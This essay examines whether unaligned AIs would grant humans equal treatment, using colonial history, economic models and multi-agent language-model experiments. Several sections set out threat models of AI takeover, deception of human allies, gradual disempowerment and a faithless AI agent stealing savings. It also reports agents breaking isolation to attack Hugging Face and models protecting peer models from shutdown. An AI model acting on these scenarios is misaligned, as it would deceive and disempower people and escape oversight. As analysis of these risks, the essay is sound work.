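The British in India wanted revenue, and most of it came from land that Indians farmed. This dependence gave Indians some leverage, but not enough to protect them from extreme hardship. The East India Company kept collecting taxes in Bengal during the famine of 1770. Warren Hastings, its governor there, reported in 1772 that it had collected more in 1771 than in 1768, even though he believed that at least a third of the inhabitants had died.

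British protection, while it lasted, helped many of India's princes keep their states. In the decade before 1857, the British annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir, refusing to recognise adopted sons. When much of northern India rebelled in 1857, many princes helped the British or stayed neutral. In 1858 Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' rights, and Britain gave up the annexation policy. At independence in 1947, more than 500 princely states still covered about two-fifths of India's area.

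The British kept the princes of colonial India in place because they found them useful, but they controlled the princes' foreign relations and could remove a ruler, as they did in Baroda in 1875. When the British left, the princes lost their patron, and the new governments of India and Pakistan soon absorbed their states. India paid its princes pensions until Parliament abolished the payments in 1971.

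On the Gold Coast, now Ghana, tropical disease discouraged European settlement. In 1897 the colonial government proposed a law to give itself control over land it considered unoccupied, but it dropped the proposal after local leaders sent a delegation to London. African smallholders kept their farms, and by 1911 the colony was the world's largest cocoa producer. Africans had secure property but second-class political standing, with little say in how Britain spent the taxes it collected on the trade.

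In South Africa, by contrast, the climate suited European farmers, who wanted both land and workers. The Natives Land Act of 1913 limited land ownership by Africans, about two-thirds of the population, to reserves covering about 7 percent of the country. This helped white employers get workers, because Africans without enough land to live on had to seek paid work in the mines and on white-owned farms. Demand for people's labour can therefore be a reason to take their land.

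The Congo under Leopold is a strong counterexample to the view that being useful keeps people safe. His agents needed villagers to collect rubber, but the villagers couldn't withhold their labor to gain better treatment, because soldiers were holding their families hostage.

AIs that no longer needed human workers would resemble the settlers in Tasmania, who wanted land, more than the tax collectors in Bengal, who needed people to tax. The AIs would want sites and materials, and the people there would be in the way. If the AIs still needed human labour, humans would be more likely to survive, but they might be brutally exploited, as the Congolese were.

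### How far the comparison carries over to AIs

Colonial history involved only humans, so conquered peoples were as intelligent as their conquerors and could learn their methods. Hume wrote that Europeans' great superiority over Indians had tempted them to throw off all restraints of justice, but that superiority lay in weapons, ships and organisation, which others could copy, as Japan did. In 1858 Japan had to accept unequal treaties much like Siam's. By 1899 it had modernised its army and laws and persuaded the Western powers to give up their separate courts there, and a year later its troops marched into Beijing alongside theirs. Japan won more equal treatment largely by becoming a power that others had to take seriously. Humans couldn't catch up with superintelligent AIs this way, so Japan's success offers little hope.

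Some colonisers also had moral scruples, which occasionally restrained the worst abuses, as in the Congo. Unaligned AIs would have none, so in this respect they may treat humans worse than colonisers treated weaker peoples. But they might also lack the colonisers' malice, and so treat humans better. If Assadi is right that racism led Jackson to give up a policy that served American interests better, AIs without such hatred might have kept to Jefferson's plan. Under that plan, the Cherokees would have lost most of their land but been spared the march west.

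Conquest also often relied on local allies. Kokotajlo (2020) recounts that Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. His force grew because he gained allies who resented Aztec rule, most importantly the people of Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo writes that the Tlaxcalans first fought the Spaniards and then joined them, supplying food, a safe place to retreat and tens of thousands of experienced warriors.

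Carballo argues that the Tlaxcalans and the Spanish understood their alliance differently. Powerful Mesoamerican states dominated and taxed others but generally let them run their own politics and religion. The Tlaxcalans expected something similar, but Spain was building an empire that governed its subjects directly. For the rest of the century, the Tlaxcalans argued for partial self-government as a recognised "Indian Republic". They sent soldiers on Spanish campaigns as far as Central America, and one of their historians took the king an illustrated account of them welcoming Cortés with turkeys. A map by the neighbouring Otomis shows Spaniards beheading people in the same encounter. Tlaxcala's usefulness to Spain and its careful version of history won it privileges that other conquered peoples lacked, but it still had to ask the Spanish king for them.

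Humans have some hope in the early stages, when an AI might want them as allies against its rivals. In *Linkpost*, Kokotajlo grants that all the AIs but one might side with humans against the odd one out, but he asks whom the winners would turn on next. As the AIs got stronger, humans would become a burden to whichever side they were on, because an AI that didn't have to worry about harming them could fight more freely. He also expects AIs to find it easier to recruit humans with false promises than with true ones. The Tlaxcalans misunderstood their Spanish allies, and AIs would be far better at deception than Cortés was.

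A final difference is that colonisers usually came from outside, whereas AIs will start out working for humans under human law. A sceptic in the same discussion made a similar point, that horses didn't build humans and humans didn't start out serving particular horses. Kokotajlo answered with an invented island, Atlantis, which Europeans discover in 1500. It has the technology of ancient Greece and cliffs that make it impossible to invade. The Atlanteans let Europeans in only as traders, craftsmen, servants and slaves. Their religion forbids them to understand European ideas, so they can use guns but can't make them, much as humans might use AIs' inventions without being able to contribute to them. By 1800 Europeans outnumber them 100 to 1 and run almost the whole economy. Kokotajlo thinks the Atlanteans would lose power, and perhaps their lives, long before then.

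Something fairly similar happened in Hawaii, whose rulers followed the prophet's advice almost exactly. Britain and France formally recognised the kingdom's independence in 1843, and it signed treaties with several powers. It let foreigners become citizens, ministers and judges, and from 1850 it let them own land. Introduced diseases killed most of the native population, and sugar planters, many of them American or of American descent, came to dominate the economy. In 1887 an armed group forced the king to accept a constitution that took away most of his power and used property requirements to deny many native Hawaiians the vote. In 1893 a small group of mostly foreign-born residents and their allies overthrew his successor, Queen Liliʻuokalani, with American marines nearby. The United States annexed the islands five years later.

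Neither Britain nor France went to war over the overthrow of Hawaii's queen. The new rulers respected private land titles, including those of Native Hawaiians, much as Assadi would expect of landowners. But they took about 1.8 million acres of crown and government land and passed it to the United States without paying the queen or her people.

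## Equal legal rights and unequal standing

After 1893, Native Hawaiians who owned land kept it under the same property law as the planters who had overthrown their queen. The fifth premise is about whether such protection amounts to equal treatment. If the first four premises hold and the AIs keep one law for everybody, humans will have equality before the law, and a court will punish theft from a human exactly as it punishes theft from an AI.

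Humans with equal legal rights might still lack equality of bargaining power, in which each side can hold out for terms about as good as the other's. A duke and a tenant farmer who sign a lease are equal before a judge, but the duke has more bargaining power because he can wait a year for another tenant, while the farmer can't go that long without a farm. Humans might also lack equality of outcome, in which humans and AIs end up with similar wealth and influence.

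Equal treatment, as defined at the start, covers only equal legal rights, meaning the same protection for life, property and contracts. It is unclear whether humans could keep those rights without equal standing.

### Pensioners and aristocrats

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects humans to live among AIs much as pensioners live among working taxpayers. By his estimate, roughly 20 percent of a six-figure American salary goes to the old. People pay this because it is easier than becoming an outlaw or leaving a country where their business is doing well. Few would give that much to a retired millionaire in Illinois out of kindness. Patel thinks AIs might accept taxes that support humans for the same reason, though not at a rate of 99 percent.

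Workers have a reason to protect pensions because they expect to be pensioners one day, but AIs will never be human and would lack the same reason to protect humans. Barnett tries to fill this gap with his argument from obsolescence. A second difference is that pensioners are powerful. Americans aged 70 and over own roughly 30 percent of household wealth, and old people vote more than the young. They need those votes because their legal claim to a pension is weak. In 1960 the Supreme Court held that workers who have paid into Social Security have no property right in their benefits, and that Congress may change them. It ruled against a Bulgarian immigrant who had lost his pension after the government deported him for past membership of the Communist Party.

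Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher at Charles University in Prague, made a similar point in reply to Patel. A state will keep sharing the wealth that AIs produce only if humans retain a lot of political influence, and he thinks few or no groups have kept their political power after losing all their economic power. His example is the European aristocracy, which Beren also uses in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). Aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the land and control of the government, at a time when factories and railways needed huge investments. Within 100 to 200 years they were minor players or irrelevant.

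The history is less tidy than either of them suggests.

| Nobility | Political power | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Declined slowly from 1832; the House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911 | Many families sold land after the 1870s, but some are still very rich |
| Prussia | Held many of the top army and government posts until 1918 | Kept large estates until 1945, when the authorities in the Soviet zone seized every estate over 100 hectares |
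| France | Lost its legal privileges in 1789 | Many families kept their land or recovered it |
| Russia | Dominated the state until 1917 | Lost whatever land it still had in 1917 |

All of these nobilities lost their political dominance, as Kulveit would expect. But the French nobility lost its privileges before France had much industry, and the Russian nobility fell while most Russians still worked on farms, so industrial growth can't fully explain either case. In Britain, where the decline was peaceful, the nobility kept political power long after land had stopped being the main source of wealth. Industry produced more of the national income than farming by the 1820s, but Lord Salisbury, a marquess, was still running the government from the House of Lords in 1902.

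Humans might have less than eighty years. The British economy doubled a little more than twice in that period. If an AI economy doubled every year and politics kept pace, humans would have between two and three years. Politics might well move more slowly than the economy, but nobody has seen an economy grow that fast.

The citizens of Qatar are a more encouraging example. They live very comfortably, though they make up only about a tenth of the country's residents and foreigners do most of the work. But they also control the gas fields, the courts and the army, and can deport a foreigner who causes trouble. Humans would be in a similar position only while they still controlled the main resources and institutions and could remove AIs that caused trouble.

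### Being outbid

Owners' share of wealth can shrink even if no one takes their property. Beren argues that when an economy changes quickly, much of the new wealth goes to newcomers who run the new industries. Investors can't easily buy into all of these industries, because many young companies are hard for outsiders to reach and some need little outside money. Suppose humans start with all the capital, and in every round of growth 1 percent of what they would have held goes to AIs instead. Humans' share falls to half after 69 rounds. Beren thinks existing owners in reality probably capture less than half of the new value. If humans' share halves in each round, it falls below 1 percent after seven rounds.

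The essay *Dos Capital* goes further and argues that the best returns would go to AIs whose job is to invest, so if AIs are allowed to own capital, they will end up controlling all of it. But the AIs would first need their own money to invest. If AIs are cheap to copy, competition for work may push their wages down to the cost of their hardware and electricity, leaving them nothing to invest. This would protect human shareholders, although the same cheap copying would have ruined human workers.

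Workers without shares would be in much more danger. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, estimates the chance that human wages will fall below what a person needs to stay alive at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years. He expects new technology to keep wages up for a while, but eventually to run into physical limits while land and energy remain scarce. Because the same land can be used for crops or computers, a large enough population of AIs would bid up its price until a human couldn't earn enough to buy food.

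Barnett represents output as

Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1,

where A is technology, L is labour (human and AI), K is capital and W is land. In a competitive market, this equation implies that a fraction c of all income goes to the owners of land, however large the economy gets. If humans receive a fraction s of all income and spend a fraction f of theirs on land, they can therefore rent

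f · s / c

of the land. Suppose land earns 10 percent of all income, and humans receive 0.1 percent and spend half of it on land. They can rent 0.5 percent of the land. The size of the economy doesn't appear in the formula, because a thousandfold increase in output gives humans a thousand times the money and raises rents a thousandfold too. Humans now use nearly half of the world's habitable land for farming, so they would have to feed themselves from about a hundredth of that area. With much better technology they might manage it.

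A human could refuse to sell his farm to AIs, but if their bids raised its market value, a tax on that value could still force him out. In California in the 1970s, house prices rose so fast that some retired owners struggled to pay their property tax. In 1978 voters capped the tax at 1 percent of a home's assessed value and let that value rise by no more than 2 percent a year until the home was sold. Humans living among AIs would need a similar limit, and they could lose the vote on it.

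### Signing bad contracts

Even humans who own enough could sign it away. A superintelligent AI might know which clause a customer will overlook and what mood makes him careless, so it wouldn't have to lie to get him to accept a bad deal. Suppose somebody agrees to 100 contracts a year, and each leaves him 0.1 percent poorer overall. No single contract would look unfair enough to take to court, but after 20 years he would have about 13.5 percent of his wealth left.

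American history has an example among parties of equal intelligence. Under the Dawes Act of 1887, the United States divided many reservations into private plots for Native Americans. Once an owner had full title, he could sell or mortgage his plot and had to pay tax on it, like any other landowner. By 1934 Native owners had lost about 27 million acres this way, two-thirds of the land that individuals had received. Some buyers cheated them, and others simply found people who were short of cash. (The government also sold tens of millions of acres of reservation land that it called surplus, so the policy as a whole was far from equal.)

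The law could give humans extra protection, such as the right to cancel any contract within a year, much as children can cancel most of theirs. But an AI would charge more to customers who could back out, or refuse to deal with them. The Dawes Act originally barred owners from selling their land for 25 years, which protected it but also made it hard to borrow against. The safest rules for humans might therefore be unequal ones that treat them as legal minors.

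### Losing influence over the law

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose control of the law without any AI plotting against them. It argues that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these institutions can't function without people. In the United States, wages and other payments for work make up around 60 percent of national output, and consumers do about 70 percent of the spending. Governments also need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate.

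AI could remove each of these needs. If most taxes came from AI companies, a government would lose little by neglecting its citizens' education or health. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and have less need to respond to their people. Automated police wouldn't refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and might prevent the crowd from gathering. AIs that drafted and interpreted laws could make them so complicated that a human couldn't use them without an AI's help.

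Taxing AIs to support humans, as Patel suggests, would solve the problem of income but further weaken humans' political influence. People can bargain with a government that needs their taxes, but they have much less to bargain with if they live on its payments instead. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because humans would depend even more on a government that had fewer reasons to listen to them.

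Equal voting rights would not help either. If 8 trillion AIs had one vote each, 8 billion humans would have about 0.1 percent of the votes, and an AI that wanted to win an election could make more copies of itself. If only humans could vote, they would have greater political rights than AIs and could use them to protect themselves, as long as the AIs that ran the police and courts accepted the results.

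In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such accounts describe a society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. He argues that they include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as people organising against the loss of their jobs and influence. Societies also respond to what they expect to happen, so major conflict could begin before the most powerful AIs exist.

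This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth. Strikes and protests work best while employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers, so early resistance could change the terms on which AIs enter society. Jedlička gives less reason to expect that humans could defend their position once nobody needed them. Kulveit and colleagues think that people might not notice what was happening or work together to stop it. They add that companies made rich by AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion.

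### Harm to bystanders

A single law about injuries could protect AIs well but humans badly, because different things injure them. An AI with a backup might lose only a day's work if an explosion destroyed its computers. A law that let whoever caused the explosion settle the matter by restoring the victim's backup and paying for the lost day would not protect humans, who have no backups. An air-quality rule that protected machinery from corrosion could likewise allow fumes that kill people.

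Courts could award compensation to the families of humans who are killed instead, but many legal systems base part of it on lost earnings. After the September 11 attacks, the US government's compensation fund paid between $250,000 and $7.1 million for each person killed, largely because their expected incomes differed. Humans who earned nothing would be at the bottom of such a scale, so AIs might find it cheaper to pay for the occasional death than to prevent it.

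Wars among AIs would be more dangerous still, since the victims might have no court to go to. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal judgement is that there is a 50 percent chance that humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to AIs and then dies out through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or some combination of these. He thinks most of this danger comes from industries that can together sustain an economy without humans. Humanity could die out this way without any AI breaking a rule against murder. A law against pollution would prevent some of these deaths only if it set limits that human bodies could tolerate.

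### A small share of a vast economy

Barnett accepts that humans' share of wealth and power may become very small, but he doesn't think this has to make them worse off. He points out that people whose wages had collapsed could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity. If AIs made the economy 10,000 times as large and humans kept 0.1 percent of it, they would have ten times today's world output. Divided equally, that would be about $140,000 a year for each of 8 billion people.

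An equal division is unlikely. The poorest half of humanity now owns about 2 percent of the world's wealth. If incomes followed the same pattern, each of those 4 billion people would get about $5,500 a year. Gifts could make up the difference. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates that if American billionaires gave 1 percent of their wealth to foreigners, their wealth would have to double 16 times before the gift came to $500,000 for every person on Earth. If it doubled every three months, this would take four years.

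These calculations measure wealth by what it can buy for human needs, so they hold only if the price of meeting those needs doesn't rise as fast as wealth. That is plausible for medicine and entertainment, which AIs could make very cheaply, but doubtful for food and houses, which need land. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, where humans are rich but have little influence, from absolute disempowerment, where they struggle to meet basic needs in a booming economy. Which one happens may depend on whether AIs compete with humans for land and energy on Earth or find it easier to expand into space.

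The comparison with aristocrats also favours Barnett here. A commenter on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* observed that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. The family of the Duke of Westminster owns about 300 acres of central London, and grew much richer as industry and trade enlarged the city. Another commenter replied that this counts only the families that survived. The duke's family also lived under laws made by people who needed houses and food as much as the family did.

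### Hiring an AI as a representative

Humans might avoid bad contracts and unreadable laws by hiring AIs to act for them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI "delegates" that would argue for people's interests and keep up with an AI economy. Some advocates want to give these delegates a fiduciary duty, the legal duty of a trustee or lawyer to put the client first.

The agent would have to be faithful, and its client couldn't easily check. Suppose an unaligned AI manages somebody's savings for 1 percent a year and values a unit next year at 0.95 units today. Its future fees are worth

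0.01 / (1 − 0.95) = 0.2,

or 20 percent of the savings. Stealing everything would bring in five times as much. A larger business doesn't remove the temptation, because an agent with a thousand such clients could rob them all on the same day.

In the 1920s many Osage people in Oklahoma were rich from oil, and the law required many of them to have guardians, usually white, to manage their money. By one government estimate, guardians had stolen at least $8 million from them before 1925. The courts that should have stopped this were part of the guardians' community.

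Other AIs could punish an agent that cheated its human client, but the third premise has to establish that they would. The alternative is an aligned AI, which doesn't want to cheat because it gives weight to its client's welfare. Software that released money only under agreed conditions could prevent simple theft, but not bad advice.

A hypothesis about unaligned AIs therefore can't rely on faithful agents, but aligned AIs could make a great difference if some existed. Another commenter on Beren's essay thinks humans would probably keep most of the capital if alignment were solved and nobody used violence. He compares this to an industrial revolution in which aristocrats with a given share of the capital also had the loyalty of the same share of industrialists and workers. But loyal AIs would have to do as well as unaligned rivals while spending part of their income on humans, the disadvantage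 described in Mohseni's model of selection.

### Which equality each writer defends

| Writer | Before the law | In bargaining power | In outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Recommends shared law and courts | Doesn't expect it | Expects a comfortable place for humans, but not a central one |
| Assadi | Wants AIs and humans to share one property system | Thinks humans can do without it | Doesn't claim it |
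| Patel | Wants AIs to have a stake in present law | Relies on what humans own at the start | Hopes for dividends and public support |
| Barnett | Defends legal rights for AIs alongside those of humans | Accepts that humans will lose it | Expects that humans could prosper with a small share |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Think legal forms could survive while losing their meaning | Want humans to keep real influence | Want humans to be able to meet their needs and direct resources |

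None of them argues that unaligned AIs would leave humans with an equal share of wealth or influence. The optimists mostly defend equality before the law, and their critics mostly doubt that legal equality would be worth much, or last, without bargaining power. Humans with few assets and no influence would still count as equals under the definition of equal treatment if the courts protected them exactly as they protected AIs. They would become second-class as soon as the AIs changed the law against them, which they could not prevent. Premise 5 could therefore be true for a time and then become false without any AI breaking a rule.

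Humans might narrow the gap in ability by changing themselves. Barnett suggests that people could upload their minds to computers and upgrade their cognition to adapt to a world run largely by AIs. Beren wants humans to prevent AIs from pursuing long-term goals independently until people can upload themselves and merge with AI systems. He thinks humans and their creations could then build out the universe as equals. Humans who made these changes would largely have become AIs themselves, and people who kept their human bodies would still depend on how AIs treated them.

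## How today's AI agents treat each other and humans

AI agents already trade, vote and divide points among themselves in laboratory games, some of which are relevant to the first three premises. Nearly all the agents are language models, which developers train first on huge amounts of human writing and then to be helpful to people.

### Copies and rivals

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them made contact anyway and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, which evaluates AI models.

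The agents were hardly rivals, although the incident looks like the kind of alliance that the critics predict. About 95 percent were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were copies of another, GPT-5.6 Sol. They were working on the same kind of task, and a researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. If copies that share an aim count as one AI, the 700 attackers amounted to one or two parties. The incident is a good reason not to count agents when judging whether a world is multipolar, but it is little evidence of whether AIs with separate goals would combine.

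However, copies of a model don't always help each other. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had a single model play three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. When GPT-4.1 played and two votes were enough to pass a plan, 15 of 24 plans passed, all at the expense of one group. When a plan needed all three votes, only two passed, and both left everyone better off. Copies with different instructions exploited each other, which the Hugging Face agents had little reason to do. Whether AIs have the same goals seems to matter more for the first premise than whether they run the same code.

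### Norms without a leader

Agents can settle on a common rule with nobody in charge. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired up agents at random from a group of 24. Each agent picked one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could remember only their last five meetings, and their instructions didn't mention a group. With all four models tested, the whole group still ended up using one letter, and groups of 200 did too.

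Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a different letter. The number needed to convert the rest of the group depended on the model and on which letter the group was using. In one case, a single agent in a group of 48 (2 percent) was enough, while in another it took 67 percent. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less popular of two letters without outside pressure.

This experiment supports part of the second premise, since it shows that even fairly simple agents can create a norm. But an agent gives up nothing by using the same letter as everyone else, whereas an AI that leaves a human's land alone gives up the use of that land. Each group also consisted of copies of one model, so the experiment can't show whether rivals would converge as easily.

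Games that reward cheating are a harder test. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, against each other and against fixed strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 percent of the time. A model's cooperativeness was easier to predict from its developer than from its size or reasoning ability.

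The last round is the most relevant to humans, because the other player can no longer retaliate. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in the first round and more than half the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 percent of final rounds, compared with 10 to 20 percent for people in similar experiments. A human without leverage would be in the position of Gemini's opponent in round ten. However, no third player was watching who might have refused to deal with Gemini later, so the result shows how a model may behave if the third premise is false but doesn't test the premise itself.

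These habits also change quickly, so a norm that suits one generation of AIs might not suit the next. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, while it rose from 8.3 percent to 56.8 percent among Google's Flash models. Size matters as well, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time.

*CoopEval* (2026) reports much less cooperation. In plain dilemmas, every modern model it tested defected throughout, perhaps because the researchers had told the models to pursue selfish goals. Cooperation returned when the researchers added mechanisms that should in theory make cooperating worthwhile, though some worked far better than others. If the second premise is true, selfish AIs should behave roughly this way.

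Models may be bad at enforcing such rules, though. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) had eleven models play a game in which each player can contribute to a common fund. In one version, players could also pay to punish each other. Punishment often raises contributions among people, but here contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on it. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions stayed the same. Eleven models are too few to prove that punishment caused the fall. Still, the third premise requires AIs to punish those that rob humans, and it would be less plausible if their punishments made everyone less cooperative.

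The results also depend on details unrelated to a model's character. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026), which mixed several models in one network, Gemma 3 cooperated 44 percent of the time under one pattern of connections between agents and 81 percent under another.

### Do models favour other models over humans?

In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues showed five models pairs of descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a language model, and asked the models to choose. Human judges chose between similar pairs. The results below are for pairs in which GPT-4 wrote the model's description.

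| Items described | Models chose GPT-4's text | Humans chose GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

There were only 13 human judges, and the models are now several generations old. Models and humans liked the film summaries about equally when GPT-3.5 had written them. Nobody told the models who had written what, so they were reacting to the writing itself. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) accept that the models may simply rate a product more highly when its description is in a familiar style. They point out that people who write their own descriptions lose sales either way.

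*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) used the same data to test whether each model preferred its own writing to that of other models. The estimated preference was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and the test would very probably have detected one of 5 points. The models therefore seem to share a preference for machine-written text, whichever company's model wrote it. That is mildly bad news for humans, since it favors models as a group over people. But a person can avoid the disadvantage by having a model write the advertisement. And buying from another seller is not theft, so a bias of this kind threatens humans' income more than their legal rights.

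AI agents may treat outsiders better when they think the outsiders are human. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) randomly split 64 agents into two groups and had them divide points between pairs of recipients. In one version, an agent could give each recipient 12 points or favour one by up to 18 to 6. When the recipients came from different groups, agents favoured their own group by about 15 to 9 on average. When the researchers put all 64 agents in one group and told them that the other group was human, the average split was close to 12 each.

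The agents thus treated participants they believed were human more fairly than they treated rival AIs. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a norm about humans that the models learned in training. The fairer treatment depends on the models believing that a human is there. No humans took part, and the agents favoured their own group again when the researchers led them to doubt that the others were human. The experiment also shows how little it takes for agents to divide into "us" and "them". For AIs that lacked the norm, the difference between humans and AIs would be a much more obvious dividing line than the one between these two groups.

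Models sometimes put another model ahead of the people they work for. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all eight models tested, from several developers, acted to protect another model from shutdown without being told to. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers considered several explanations, including imitation of how people protect each other, a general reluctance to harm other agents, and something like solidarity among AIs. A reluctance to harm other agents might extend to humans, while solidarity among AIs would exclude them.

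### Why present models can't settle the question

The hypothesis is about unaligned AIs, whereas developers train current models to be helpful and to avoid harming people. The equal split in the points experiment probably results from that training, so we shouldn't expect the same from an AI that only wanted more digits of pi. Current models do misbehave, as the attack on Hugging Face shows, but an agent that breaks rules to get a better test score can still have some regard for people.

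A second complication is that models learn from human writing, which is full of stories about thieves nobody trusts and about people who stick with their own kind. If a model shuns an agent that robbed a helpless person, it may have inferred that the robber could harm it too, or it may be repeating what people usually say about robbers. Only the first reason would carry over to an unaligned superintelligent AI.

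Today's models also can't do most of what worries the critics. They can't merge, or prove their intentions to each other by showing their code. They run on computers that humans own, so even perfect fairness to humans today would not test the fourth premise. The stakes in the games are also tiny. An agent that loses 50 points has lost nothing it needs, so its choices may be little evidence of what it would do if a power station were at stake.

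These differences may bias the evidence in different directions. Training may make today's models look kinder to humans than unaligned AIs would be. Today's models are also clumsy at punishment, which may make AI norms look weaker than superintelligent AIs could make them.

### An experiment with a powerless third party

A direct test of the third premise would let agents rob someone who can't retaliate, then measure whether other agents trust them less. Ali's majority votes include such a robbery but end there, so they don't show whether the winners face consequences later.

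The experiment could use models from several developers and have two stages. In the first, an agent can take points from a human bystander who can do nothing about it. The bystander should be a real person who is paid for the remaining points, since models may behave differently if they suspect the human is fictional. In the second stage, another agent sees what the first agent did, receives 10 points, and decides how many to entrust to the first agent. The experimenters triple the points it hands over, and the first agent decides how many to give back.

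To isolate the effect of the robbery, the researchers would randomly assign each partner a record of having robbed nobody, another agent, or the human. Suppose the results were these (the numbers are invented).

| Partner's record | Average points entrusted |
|---|---|
| Robbed nobody | 8 |
| Robbed another agent | 2 |
| Robbed the human | 7 |

An agent would then lose 6 points of trust for robbing another agent and 1 point for robbing the human. That 1-point loss would satisfy the third premise, but humans would be second-class. Equal treatment would require the last number to be about 2 as well. If it were 8, robbing the human would lead to no loss of trust, and the third premise would fail in this setting.

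A few variations would help to explain the result:

- *Guaranteed repayment.* If software forces the partner to return a fair share, a selfish agent has no reason to avoid a robber. An agent that still avoids one is expressing disapproval, which an unaligned AI might not share.
- *A retired AI as the victim.* This would test Barnett's argument from obsolescence. If agents distrust those who rob an old model but not those who rob a human, they are drawing the line that his argument needs them not to draw.
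- *A change in the law.* The rules could state that humans own nothing. If trust in those who take from humans then recovers, the norm depended on the law, which AIs might one day control.
- *A bribe.* The robber could offer a higher return than honest partners do. The extra return needed to win back the other agents would show how much they will pay to keep the norm.

The researchers should also let agents choose whether to rob the human, then check whether those that rob him cheat their partners more often. If they don't, any distrust of them is a mistake that smarter agents would probably stop making.

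The researchers could get closer to unaligned AIs by repeating the experiment with agents that have never seen human text and have learned only to collect points. Such agents would be much less capable than language models, but any distrust they showed would have to come from being cheated. The researchers could also repeat the experiment with each new generation of language models. If the penalty for robbing an agent held steady as models improved but the penalty for robbing a human shrank, humans would have reason to worry well before superintelligent AI arrived.
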